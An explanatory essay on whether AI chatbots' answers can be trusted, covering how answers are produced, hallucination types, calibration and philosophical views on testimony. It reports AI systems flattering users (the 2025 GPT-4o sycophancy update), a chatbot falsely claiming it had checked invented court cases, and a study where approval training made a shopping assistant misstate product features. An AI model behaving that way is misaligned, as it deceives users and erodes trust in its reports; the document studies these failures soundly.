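# Whether AI systems can be trusted to tell their users the truth, and how to check what they say

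## What it means to rely on an AI system for the truth

AI systems such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer factual questions on almost any subject in ordinary prose, within seconds. Each is built on a language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. Many of the answers are right, but the wrong ones tend to read just as well. *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, a help page from ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, warns users that the model may express high confidence in an incorrect answer and advises them to treat its output as a first draft.

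*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that nobody has the time or the means to master every subject, so everyone depends on scientists, journalists and other experts. Philosophers call learning something by being told it "testimony". It is less clear whether a language model can give testimony, because testimony ordinarily comes from a person who believes what they say and can answer for it. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) uses the weaker term "testimony-like", since the output consists of fluent, confident sentences that people take into their own reasoning much as they would a colleague's word.

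### How a system produces an answer

Suppose a traveller in Britain asks, the night before a flight, whether a large bottle of shampoo can go in hand luggage. In 2026, the answer depends on the airport. Britain introduced a 100 ml limit in 2006. Heathrow dropped it in January 2026, after installing new scanners, and now allows up to two litres, according to JOE's *London Heathrow makes major rule change*. Some other airports have also dropped the limit. In November 2025, the British government's page *Hand luggage restrictions at UK airports* listed 100 ml as the limit at most airports and advised travellers to check the rules for the return journey too.

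A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) explains that the model takes in some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system then picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. If the text is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, followed by a cue for an answer, the most likely next token is "Charles". Once "Charles" is part of the text, the most likely next token is "Darwin".

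The system usually draws each token at random, favouring the probable ones, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours them. The same question can therefore get different answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes how staff asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the company's researchers, and got three different dates, all wrong.

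The probabilities come from the first and longest stage of training, called pretraining. The training procedure goes through an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and at each position adjusts the model to make the word that came next more probable. Nothing in this procedure labels a statement as true or false. For the shampoo question, "100 ml" is a very probable continuation because nearly twenty years of web pages give that as the limit, and a model whose training text ends in 2025 has no record of Heathrow's change taking effect.

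Two more stages turn the predictor into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on example questions and commands paired with suitable responses. In preference training, raters choose the better of two responses to the same request, and developers train the model to produce the kind of response raters prefer. The raters are usually people, but another language model can also do the rating.

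A rater's preferences can influence the answers a model learns to give. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can earn a higher reward than an admission of ignorance. For example, a rater who does not know the current airport rules about liquids could easily score "No, the limit is 100 ml" above "it depends on both of your airports, and the rules have been changing", because the first answer is tidier. Automatic scoring can also encourage guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students who do better by guessing on an exam that gives no credit for blank answers.

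Ratings can also reward agreement. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy. A traveller who types "they've scrapped the 100 ml rule everywhere now, haven't they?" invites this sort of error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) traces part of the tendency to human raters, who prefer responses that agree with them. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o caused the problem on a large scale. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts and fueled their anger. The company began withdrawing the update three days after its release. The update had added a training signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The software developer Willison (2025) highlighted OpenAI's judgement that its changes, taken together, had weakened its main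 training signal. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before the traveller's question reaches the model, the company adds text called a system prompt. It sets the model's role and tone, and users do not normally see it. Jurafsky and Martin's minimal example is an instruction to give concise and correct answers. Those two aims can conflict, since a short answer would leave out the warning about the return flight.

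Many systems can also search the web. The software runs a query, places text from the pages it finds alongside the question, and the model continues from there. ChatGPT has search switched on by default. Search can fill the gap left by old training text, but it may also turn up an article that was correct when it came out and is wrong now. Shortlist's *Heathrow Airport now lets you take your big shampoo* recounts that London City Airport raised its liquid limit to two litres, then went back to 100 ml in June 2024. An answer can also misstate what an accurate page says. Baker's *The UK’s airport liquid rules for 2026* reports that passengers can leave liquids inside their bags at all UK airports, and that several major airports have dropped the 100 ml limit. An answer that merges these two changes would wrongly say that all UK airports have dropped the limit, and a passenger who relied on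 it could lose a bottle at security.

### Four ways an answer can fail

A hallucination is a plausible but false or unsupported statement produced by a language model. People apply the word to errors that have little in common, which matters when trying to catch them. An answer to the shampoo question might invent a one-litre limit at Heathrow, give the old 100 ml rule as current, or infer that the airport on the way home allows two litres because Heathrow does. It might also correctly report that Heathrow has scrapped the 100 ml limit but never mention the flight home.

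Journalists have collected real cases of all four failures. The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes a study that year in which staff at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. The companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sorts the errors by type. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study, so its cases show what each failure looks like but are a poor guide to how often it happens today.

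A made-up fact has no source. When asked whether Türkiye is in the European Union, ChatGPT linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". The EU has no official policy of that name.

An outdated fact is harder to spot, because it was once true and many pages still support it. In May 2025, ChatGPT answered the question "Who is the Pope?" with Francis, who had died, even though the page it found and cited correctly named Leo XIV. This may have happened because its training data contained so much older text.

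An AI system can draw a faulty inference from correct facts. Perplexity found nothing on the site 1tv.ge about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, he had not. The journalist who assessed the answer pointed out that a lack of information on the site did not amount to a denial.

A selection of facts can mislead even when every sentence is true. ChatGPT wrote that of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. It left out a fact from the source it cited, that only 29 of the 219 had enough data for a judgement. The answer therefore suggests a figure of roughly 11%, when the figure for the events that scientists could assess was 86%. Someone who checks the answer number by number will find no error. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, treats the general problem as a matter of honesty, and its January 2026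 guidance for the model rules out creating false impressions through outright falsehoods, technically true statements or selective emphasis.

Any of these errors does less damage if the answer carries a warning. The plainest warning is to abstain, by replying "I don't know" instead of answering. A system can also state how confident it is in an answer, which helps the user if the stated confidence matches the system's accuracy. This match is called calibration. When a system is well calibrated, 80% of the claims it holds with 80% confidence are true. A well-calibrated system can still be wrong often. If it puts 60% confidence on each of a hundred claims, about forty of them should turn out false, and a user who sees the 60% can plan for that. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions,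 but everyday answers seldom come with a percentage.

Users also have to know how to interpret a warning, such as a system declining to answer. Karnatak and colleagues describe AVA-AI, a professional research tool that answers from a fixed collection of reports. When the collection held about 50 reports, the tool declined to answer 40–70% of the time, and users took this as a sign that it was not very good. After the collection grew to more than 4,000 World Bank reports, the rate fell below 10%, and users began to treat these non-answers as information about the evidence.

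### Accuracy, trustworthiness and justified reliance

The question "Can I trust it?" combines three others. The first is whether this answer is true. The second is whether the system deserves trust, which depends on whether it is competent and open about its limits. The third is whether this particular user is right to rely on the answer without checking it, given what they know and what they could lose.

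An AI system might give the same limit for liquids in hand luggage, "up to two litres", for every airport in Britain. A traveller leaving from Heathrow who believes it gets their shampoo through security. The answer is accurate for Heathrow, but the traveller is lucky, because the system does not deserve trust on this subject. A member of Heathrow's security staff could accept the same answer with good reason, because they already know the rule.

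A system that is right about airport rules 99 times in 100 can still give a false answer if an airport changed its limit on liquids this morning. The system still deserves trust on airport rules, and a traveller who knows its record can reasonably rely on it when only a cheap bottle of shampoo is at risk. If the bottle held expensive perfume, the same traveller should check the airport's website, because the chance of error is the same but there is more to lose.

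Karnatak and colleagues argue that the usual tests don't show whether an individual user has good reasons for relying on an AI system. Tests of accuracy, safety or fairness examine the system and its output, while behavioural studies examine whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. A person can score perfectly on the behavioural measure for bad reasons, such as accepting a correct answer because the design of the page encouraged them to go along with it. Karnatak and colleagues call it uninformed deference when a user accepts an answer because that is the easiest thing to do, and informed deference when the user follows signals that track reliability. They worry most about misinformed deference, where a careful user follows signals of reliability that turn out to be worthless.

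### Three views of what trust requires

One view is that a good track record is enough to justify relying on an AI system. This view draws on reliabilism, the philosophical position that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Marchal and colleagues note that, on this account, an AI system doesn't need to understand the truth as long as it reliably tracks it.

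Another view is that a language model cannot vouch for anything, however often it is right. Hicks, Humphries and Slater argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that such programs cannot be concerned with truth. They take the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguishes it from lying because bullshit need not be false, in a passage quoted by Language Log under the same title.

The remaining view is that trust depends on outside checks, which means people must be able to inspect the grounds for an answer, challenge it and get it corrected. Karnatak and colleagues base their account on the user's ability to do this. Marchal and colleagues also want AI systems to state their claims in a form that others can test and prove wrong.

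Evidence will not settle the philosophical part of the disagreement, but much of the rest is about facts. The case for relying on a track record is stronger if developers can train false answers away, and weaker if errors remain common in current systems. The case for outside checks depends a good deal on whether citations help readers verify an answer. If models slant their answers towards their users or their makers, a record that counts only false statements will not show it. On any of these views, it matters whether people notice wrong answers.

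## The view that a good track record is enough

The case for relying on a track record begins with how people ordinarily judge beliefs. Suppose Jones believes he has just seen a mountain goat. His belief is better justified if he had a good look at it from 30 yards away than if he glimpsed it far off. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) says this is because a hasty glance leads to false beliefs more often than a long look at close range. His theory, reliabilism, holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, such as perception, memory or good reasoning, but not guesswork or wishful thinking.

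The process that produces a belief does not have to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Goldman set no minimum reliability, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts it well above 50%. The believer also does not have to be able to defend the belief. Someone who learned Lincoln's year of birth from a good source is still justified in believing it after forgetting the source.

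In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) starts from beliefs he holds without evidence of his own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could investigate any one of them but not all, and he suspects he lacks the mathematical ability ever to follow the case for relativity. He concludes that it is often rational for laypeople to defer to experts whose reasoning they cannot check, and that anyone who always refused would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not have known where a given number in the paper came from.

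### Reliability without understanding

Hardwig's argument does not cover AI systems as it stands. In his account, the layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons, and he insists that a chain of authority must end with someone who has the evidence. A language model may have no reasons at all. Reliabilism avoids this difficulty by treating acceptance of a particular AI system's answers as a way of forming beliefs. If the answers are usually true, the beliefs are justified even if the system has no reasons for them.

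Marchal and colleagues cite Goldman for this inference, but the inference goes further than he did. With some hesitation, he counted only processes inside the believer's own nervous system. To apply the theory to AI, a reliabilist has to count the source as well. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg does this for human testimony, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. On his account, if a witness's view of an event was slightly too poor to justify their own belief, a listener who accepts the story is not justified either, however carefully they listened.

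Even philosophers who are skeptical of language models can accept that they are useful sources. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that a model's sentences have no literal meaning because the model lacks the intentions that meaning requires, but it accepts that people can use those sentences to acquire true beliefs and even knowledge.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, applies reliabilism to algorithms whose inner workings nobody can follow. He compares them to microscopes, which scientists trust because their makers applied the laws of optics, their users know what they are looking at, and other scientists can reject bad observations. He does not think a high test score is enough to justify trusting an algorithm. In 2016, the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from non-criminals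 by their faces, and reported about 95% accuracy. Durán denies that this result justifies believing that a given person is a criminal. He points out that developers can manufacture a high score through their choice of data and settings, and he doubts that this one would hold up on a larger and more varied set of photos. About four in ten of the photos showed people whom the police wanted or the courts had convicted, a much higher share than in an ordinary crowd. Durán cares about how an algorithm would perform across the cases people will use it for, and he treats a past score only as evidence of that.

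### The comparison with alternatives

Someone who doesn't ask a chatbot still has to get the answer from somewhere, so a chatbot should be compared with a search engine, a friend or the person's own judgement, any of which can also be wrong. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out a strong version of this view, the track-record argument, which philosophers first made about human authorities. According to this argument, if a source reliably does better than a person, that person should replace their own view with the source's, because mixing in their own reasons risks making the result less accurate.

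A simple calculation supports this view. Suppose an AI system is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a user is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The system alone will be right on 28.5% of the questions and the user alone on 3.5%, so they will disagree on 32%. When they disagree, the system will be right about 89% of the time.

In 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, compared chatbots with search engines. NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had pushed between December 2025 and July 2026, and NPR put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a thousand-year-old monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the false premise, according to *AI chatbots beat search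 engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), which an AI system drafted and human editors revised.

The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers (7%). The search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages of results (15%). They also produced 62 AI summaries, which debunked most of the stories but failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries were mostly right, but Bing's appeared for fewer than half of the questions and failed on most of those. Google objected that many of the supposed failures still gave useful context and links, and that people rarely type such queries. Mike Caulfield, who researches digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that "you would be ecstatic" if three-quarters of students got these questions right with a search engine.

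The comparison probably makes the search engines look better than they are. NPR failed a page only if all its relevant links offered false information, so a page with one good link passed even if a reader would have clicked on a bad one. But all 300 results come from the same 30 questions, and a few awkward ones could shift both rates. The questions also concern a single subject, foreign propaganda, on which fact-checkers often publish corrections that a chatbot can find. The test is good evidence that a chatbot does better than a page of links on that subject, but not on pension rules or skin rashes. A general chatbot takes questions on anything, while Lange's examples of AI systems outperforming experts are also specialised, such as tools that in some cases detect cancer on medical scans earlier and more precisely than doctors.

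### The reference-class problem

An overall accuracy figure can be correct and still mislead the person who relies on it. Suppose an AI system answers 95% of questions correctly, but a tenth of the questions concern rules that changed recently, such as the limits on liquids at British airports, and it answers only 60% of those correctly.

| Kind of question | Asked | Answered correctly | Accuracy |
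|---|---|---|---|
| Recently changed rules | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Everything else | 900 | 890 | 98.9% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

The system makes 50 mistakes, and 40 of them fall in a tenth of the questions. A traveller asking about shampoo therefore faces a 40% chance of a wrong answer, eight times the overall error rate. A traveller who thinks it equally likely that the rule has or hasn't changed should have about 79% confidence in the answer, halfway between the system's accuracy on that tenth and its accuracy on the rest.

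Suppose the user who is right 70% of the time does as well on recently changed rules, where the system is right 60% of the time. The user is right and the system wrong on 28% of these questions, and the reverse is true on 18%, so the user is right in about 61% of disagreements. A user who has learned from the system's overall record to defer will do worse on these questions than one who ignores the system.

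Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. As *Reviving Frequentism* (2021) explains, a single event can belong to many collections, and each may give it a different probability. The shampoo question is about travel, Britain, a rule that changed this year and one particular airport. Reliabilists face the same problem, which they call the generality problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith looks out of his window one sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree near his house. The process that produced his belief could be described as perception, vision, or seeing a maple tree on a sunny afternoon, and these may differ in reliability. Goldman himself saw that a process defined so narrowly that it happened only once would be either completely reliable or completely unreliable.

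Real chatbots vary a lot in accuracy from one class of question to another. Abu-Fadel cites work by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others on false narratives with little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of the narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that none had. The figures also depend on what testers count as a failure. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, found that Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time. The chatbots NPR tested also left about a quarter of the false stories without a debunking, but NPR's failure rate was only 7% because it counted only some of those answers as failures. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, thinks a single truth percentage for chatbots makes no sense, because the rate depends on the product, the date, the topic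 and the wording of the question.

### Narrower records and stated confidence

A reliabilist can reply that people should use narrower track records. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist, a rule that *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* examines. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) similarly defines a person as justified in accepting a system's output if the system is reliable for the task in question. On this view, the traveller should use the 60% figure rather than the 95% one.

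A track record on a narrow class of questions rests on few cases. If testers ask a system ten questions about airport rules and it gets nine right, a standard 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such questions runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. With 90 right out of 100, the interval shrinks to roughly 82% to 95%, but by the time anyone has written and marked a hundred such questions, the rules or the system may have changed. A record can go out of date quickly. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that in NewsGuard's tests, the share of chatbot answers on news topics containing false information rose from 18% to 35% in a year. Most chatbots declined most questions about news and politics in 2024 but answered every prompt a year later. A tester's results may also differ from what a particular user sees on the same day. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions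 About Our Methodology* lists subscription tier, location, language and earlier conversation among the things that can affect an answer.

Users can keep their own record of how often an AI system is right, but only if they check its answers against something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a driver, Roxanne, who reads "full" on her fuel gauge, concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right. After many such readings she decides that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank any other way. Magnus recalls a 2023 case in which ChatGPT gave a lawyer court decisions that did not exist. When the lawyer asked whether they were real, it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no way to consult. The court fined the lawyer and a colleague.

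*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that a track record does not remove the need to ask what a system understands, because people trying to tell its reliable answers from its unreliable ones end up asking this anyway, even if they avoid the word. This is a fair point about new kinds of question, where a user has to guess how far past success will carry over. It is weaker where testers have already tested the system on the kind of question at hand, because the user can look up the result.

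Calibrated confidence could spare users the job of classifying questions. In the worked example, the system would give 60% confidence to each answer about a recently changed rule and 99% to the rest. But 95% of the 1,000 answers are right, so a system that gave 95% confidence to every answer would also be perfectly calibrated, and the traveller would be no better off. Developers can also require the stated confidence to match accuracy within many groups of cases. But *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that two models can fit the data equally well on a large collection of groups and still disagree widely about individual cases. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) adds that anyone who knew the right group for each case could look up that group's rate, and would not need calibration within groups to avoid misreading the scores.

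The reliabilist's reply therefore works best for a system with one stable task and many checked results. A hospital that has tested a scan-reading tool on thousands of its own patients knows which record applies to the next patient. Someone who asks a general chatbot an unusual question usually does not know which record applies. Goldman would say that this person's belief may still be justified, because people can have justified beliefs without knowing that they are justified. That may be right as philosophy, but it does not help the traveller decide whether to pack the shampoo. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between animal knowledge, which comes from a reliable process, and reflective knowledge, which also includes a justification for the method. An accurate chatbot can give the traveller animal knowledge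 without reflective knowledge.

However, Goldman's theory requires people to use the evidence they have. He imagines a man, Jones, who has accurate memories of being seven. Jones's parents, whom he has every reason to trust, falsely tell him that he had amnesia and that the memories are not real. If Jones still believes his memories, he is not justified, even though his memory is reliable. A traveller makes the same mistake if she has read that airport rules are changing but still relies on a chatbot's overall record.

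Lange turns this caution into a rule. By default, people should defer to a system with a well-established advantage over them. They should hold back if the question is outside the domain where the system has proved reliable, if the system shows bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if they know something that the system plausibly did not take into account. A different limit on the airport's website, for example, would be reason enough to leave the big bottle at home.

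## The view that a language model cannot vouch for what it says

Suppose a chatbot answered every question about British airports correctly for a year. On the track-record view, that would be an excellent reason to believe its next answer. Some philosophers think the chatbot still could not vouch for that answer, because a language model can neither care whether what it says is true nor be held responsible if it is false. A Heathrow employee who tells a passenger that a two-litre bottle is allowed through security normally cares whether that is true, and is held responsible if security takes the bottle.

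### Bullshit as indifference to truth

The best-known version of this view comes from Hicks and colleagues, who build on Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. In that account, a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs about them. A bullshitter misrepresents his purpose, though he may not misrepresent the facts or his beliefs. He seems to be telling people how things are, but he has some other aim. One example is a student who tries to sound knowledgeable without having done the reading.

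Frankfurt wavered over whether a bullshitter has to intend to mislead anyone, so Hicks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of bullshit. Soft bullshit is anything a speaker says without concern for its truth. Hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. Hicks and colleagues are certain that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, but more tentative about whether it produces hard bullshit.

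Hicks and colleagues argue that the weaker claim holds whether or not ChatGPT has intentions. If it has none, it does not intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, which is to produce text like a human's, and this makes it convincing rather than accurate. True sentences are often likely continuations of a text, so the program will say true things more often than chance, but so does a skilled bullshitter. Hicks and colleagues also object to the word "hallucination", because it suggests that a system normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. In their view, the same process produces both true and false sentences.

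The first half of this argument shows less than the word "bullshit" suggests. Hicks and colleagues admit that a rock has no intention to tell the truth either, but they answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like somebody's attempt to say something. That is a good reason to warn people that the text's appearance can mislead them, but not to expect false answers. A pocket calculator has no concern for truth, and it is almost always right. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* objects that Frankfurt built his definition around people, who have beliefs.

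The second half relies on an outdated description of training. Predicting the next word rewards plausible text, but developers now also reward models for correct solutions to problems that software can check, such as sums and programming tasks. Marchal and colleagues report that researchers have extended this kind of training to questions that software cannot check, by having a second model judge the answers against written criteria. None of this gives a model a concern for truth, but accuracy has helped to shape the model, so "convincing rather than accurate" no longer describes everything developers select for.

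Hicks and colleagues offer two arguments for the stronger claim. The first is that the intention belongs to ChatGPT's makers, who designed it to come across as a normal conversational partner. The second is that training resembles artificial selection, by which breeders shape plants and animals. Some philosophers think selection gives a thing a function and that functions resemble intentions, so a program selected for imitating a speaker could count as intending to pass for one. Hicks and colleagues concede that this argument depends on controversial views about the mind.

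The argument about the makers is easier to assess, because companies sometimes do deceive people through machines. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) gives the example of a call centre's recorded message that "your call is third in line". The designers may have picked the number to keep callers patient. The paper also describes Google Duplex, a 2018 system that phoned restaurants in a natural human voice to book tables. Critics accused Google of deceiving people into thinking they were talking to a person. But a company that tells its users they are dealing with an AI system that makes mistakes is not obviously hiding what the system does. The charge of hard bullshit therefore fits a machine that poses as a person much better than it fits an ordinary chatbot.

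### Measuring indifference

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to measure a language model's indifference to truth. They compare what the model claims with what they call its internal belief, which is the probability it gives to a statement when asked about the same matter in a multiple-choice question. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between the internal probability of each statement (from 0 to 1) and the model's explicit claim (1 for "true", 0 for "false"). A score near 0 means that the claims closely follow the probabilities, and a score near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated.

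Suppose a model gives probabilities of 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% to the statements that four airports have dropped the 100 ml limit. If it answers "yes" for the first two airports and "no" for the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it answers "yes" for the first and last and "no" for the middle two, r is 0 and the index is 1. A consistent liar would also score near 0 on the index, but r would be negative rather than positive. This fits Frankfurt's account, since a liar has to keep track of the truth. Honest mistakes score low too, because the claims still match the model's internal probabilities.

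Liang and colleagues also tested what happens when developers train a model to please its users. They set up an AI shopping assistant for a user who wanted a particular feature, and checked whether the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had it. In some cases the assistant had information that the product had the feature, in others it had information that the product lacked the feature, and in the rest it had no information either way. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b, a small model from 2024, claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

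| Information the assistant had | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The association between the information and the claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Liang and colleagues found that the model had become less likely to report the truth, although it was not much worse at recognizing it.

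These results only partly support Hicks and colleagues. Training for approval produced something very like a salesman's bullshit, but before that training the model's claims had depended quite heavily on the facts. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are by nature indifferent to the truth. Such indifference comes in degrees, and developers can raise or lower it. Hicks and colleagues could reply that a probability inside a model is not a belief, and that a model without beliefs cannot be sincere. That may be so, but a user has more reason to care whether the claims follow the evidence. The percentages are weak evidence about current systems, because the model was small and today's developers train for much more than a shopper's immediate satisfaction.

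### Whether a machine can tell anyone anything

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) raises an objection about responsibility that would apply even to a model with a perfect 0 on the Bullshit Index. The paper follows the philosopher Robert Brandom, who regards asserting something as an action. Someone who asserts that an object is pure copper is committed to its conducting electricity and not being aluminium, and owes reasons to anyone who disagrees. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who walks confidently into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child is not about to flee, so he cannot really mean what he says.

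Sparrow and Flenady add that nobody can hold a machine responsible, because responsibility makes sense only for something that could feel remorse or suffer punishment. They ask how anyone would tell whether a thing that looked like a filing cabinet felt remorse. Other philosophers have different reasons for denying that machines can be responsible, but the argument depends only on the conclusion they share. If asserting requires responsibility, and machines cannot bear it, then machines cannot assert or testify, and their output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it.

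The forum post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* argues that anyone who publicly asserts something should stake some reputation on it, so two identical texts can deserve different reactions depending on who or what produced them.

"Worthless" is too strong, though, as one of Sparrow and Flenady's own examples shows. Brandom describes a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot has no concept of red and cannot defend its claim, but a listener can still infer that something red is nearby, because the squawks and the red things reliably go together. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to these squawks. They grant nearly all that a defender of track records asks for, since they accept that a person can watch a machine over time, conclude that its outputs are a reliable sign of something, and form beliefs from them, as long as the person takes responsibility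 for doing so.

They also note that ChatGPT could sometimes report that red things are coloured but could not stop when a light turned red, and they treat this as a reason to doubt that it has the concept "red". This part of the argument is weak because engineers could remove the limitation. Driverless cars already stop at red lights, and a language model given control of one would too. The car still could not answer for an accident, so the argument depends mostly on whether a system can take responsibility.

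The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the sceptical conclusion and defend attributing assertion and belief to AI systems. Their 2021 book attributes conceptual content to AI outputs, and their 2025 paper *Going Whole Hog* defends AI cognition. Schlangen (2025), a linguist, describes how people can draw opposite conclusions from the premise that assertion requires personhood. Someone who is sure that language models are not persons can conclude that they do not assert, while someone who is sure that they do assert can conclude that they are persons. Schlangen thinks chatbots can produce only "loose talk". *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a similar choice between denying that chatbots speak and broadening the notion of responsibility. Marsili, in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, declines to pick a single definition of assertion. AI outputs meet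 some definitions better than others, which Marsili thinks explains why people feel that chatbots assert in one sense and not in another.

Whether a chatbot's answer counts as an assertion matters little to the traveller with the shampoo, because neither calling it one nor finding someone to take the blame makes it more likely to be true. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act (2026)* allows that a model's output may work as a "proxy assertion" if a person with the right standing authorises or adopts it, but distinguishes accepting responsibility for a claim from having grounds for it. If a chatbot company promised to pay for every bottle that security confiscated, travellers would have less to lose by believing its answers. The promise would be evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the company would not have made it unless it expected few mistakes.

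### Messengers and thermometers

People do not always vouch for what they pass on either. Freiman and Miller imagine a constable who wonders how his wife, Betty, is doing. He asks the paperboy, who asks a woman nearby, who shouts to a neighbour, who shouts to Betty. Her answer, "She's fine", comes back along the same chain. If the constable protests that Betty was ill that morning, the paperboy can fairly reply that he is only passing on what he heard. He is responsible for relaying the message accurately, not for whether it is true, yet the constable has still learned from him how his wife is.

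The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker makes a similar concession about machines. In a 2015 passage quoted by Freiman and Miller, she writes that a passenger who learns that an airport's departure announcements are automated has no less reason to believe them, because they still relay what is known. In *Real and Fake Testimony*, Fricker (2023) calls ChatGPT's output "fake testimony" because it mimics an intentional act of communication without being one, and asks whether this changes how such output can spread information.

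Somebody at the airport knows when an announced flight leaves, and Betty knows how she feels, but a chatbot's answer may not come from anyone who knows whether it is true. When a language model writes "two litres", it may be repeating a page whose author had checked the rule, or it may be producing a number that merely fits the sentence, and the traveller can't tell which from the answer.

Freiman and Miller call the airport announcement "quasi-testimony". An output qualifies only if the machine's designers built it to produce something people experience much like testimony, and if the output conforms to a standard close to the one that would apply to a human speaker. A chatbot easily meets the first condition, but the second is more doubtful because OpenAI tells users to treat ChatGPT's output as a first draft. In 2020, Freiman and Miller assumed that machines follow scripts and cannot easily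 switch contexts. They wrote that quasi-testimony would need rethinking if this changed, and language models now produce unscripted text on almost any subject.

People learn from thermometers, even though thermometers make no assertions. A father who reads 38.2°C learns that his daughter has a fever, although the manufacturer has vouched for the thermometer in general but not for this reading. The philosopher Ernest Sosa concludes that learning from testimony is a form of learning from an instrument, since both depend on the source reliably indicating the truth. Functionalists and reliabilists apply the same reasoning to AI systems. If they are right, nobody has to vouch for each answer.

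Freiman and Miller think Sosa takes the reliability of instruments too much for granted. An instrument stays reliable because its makers and users keep working on it. Water and mercury thermometers once agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath. Scientists adjusted the thermometers until their readings matched as closely as possible, chose the ones they judged best, and used those as the standard for the next generation of instruments. Even the standard second comes from a weighted average of several atomic clocks, which people have to recalibrate when they drift too far apart.

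A working thermometer responds to the current temperature, but a language model may have no such connection to its subject. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, considers the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A laboratory can produce it by running a calibrated test, whose logs and standards would expose an error. A model that works only from text can produce the same sentence because such numbers fit that kind of report. The sentence means the same thing in both cases, but the model would probably have written it even if the sample had contained twice as much lead.

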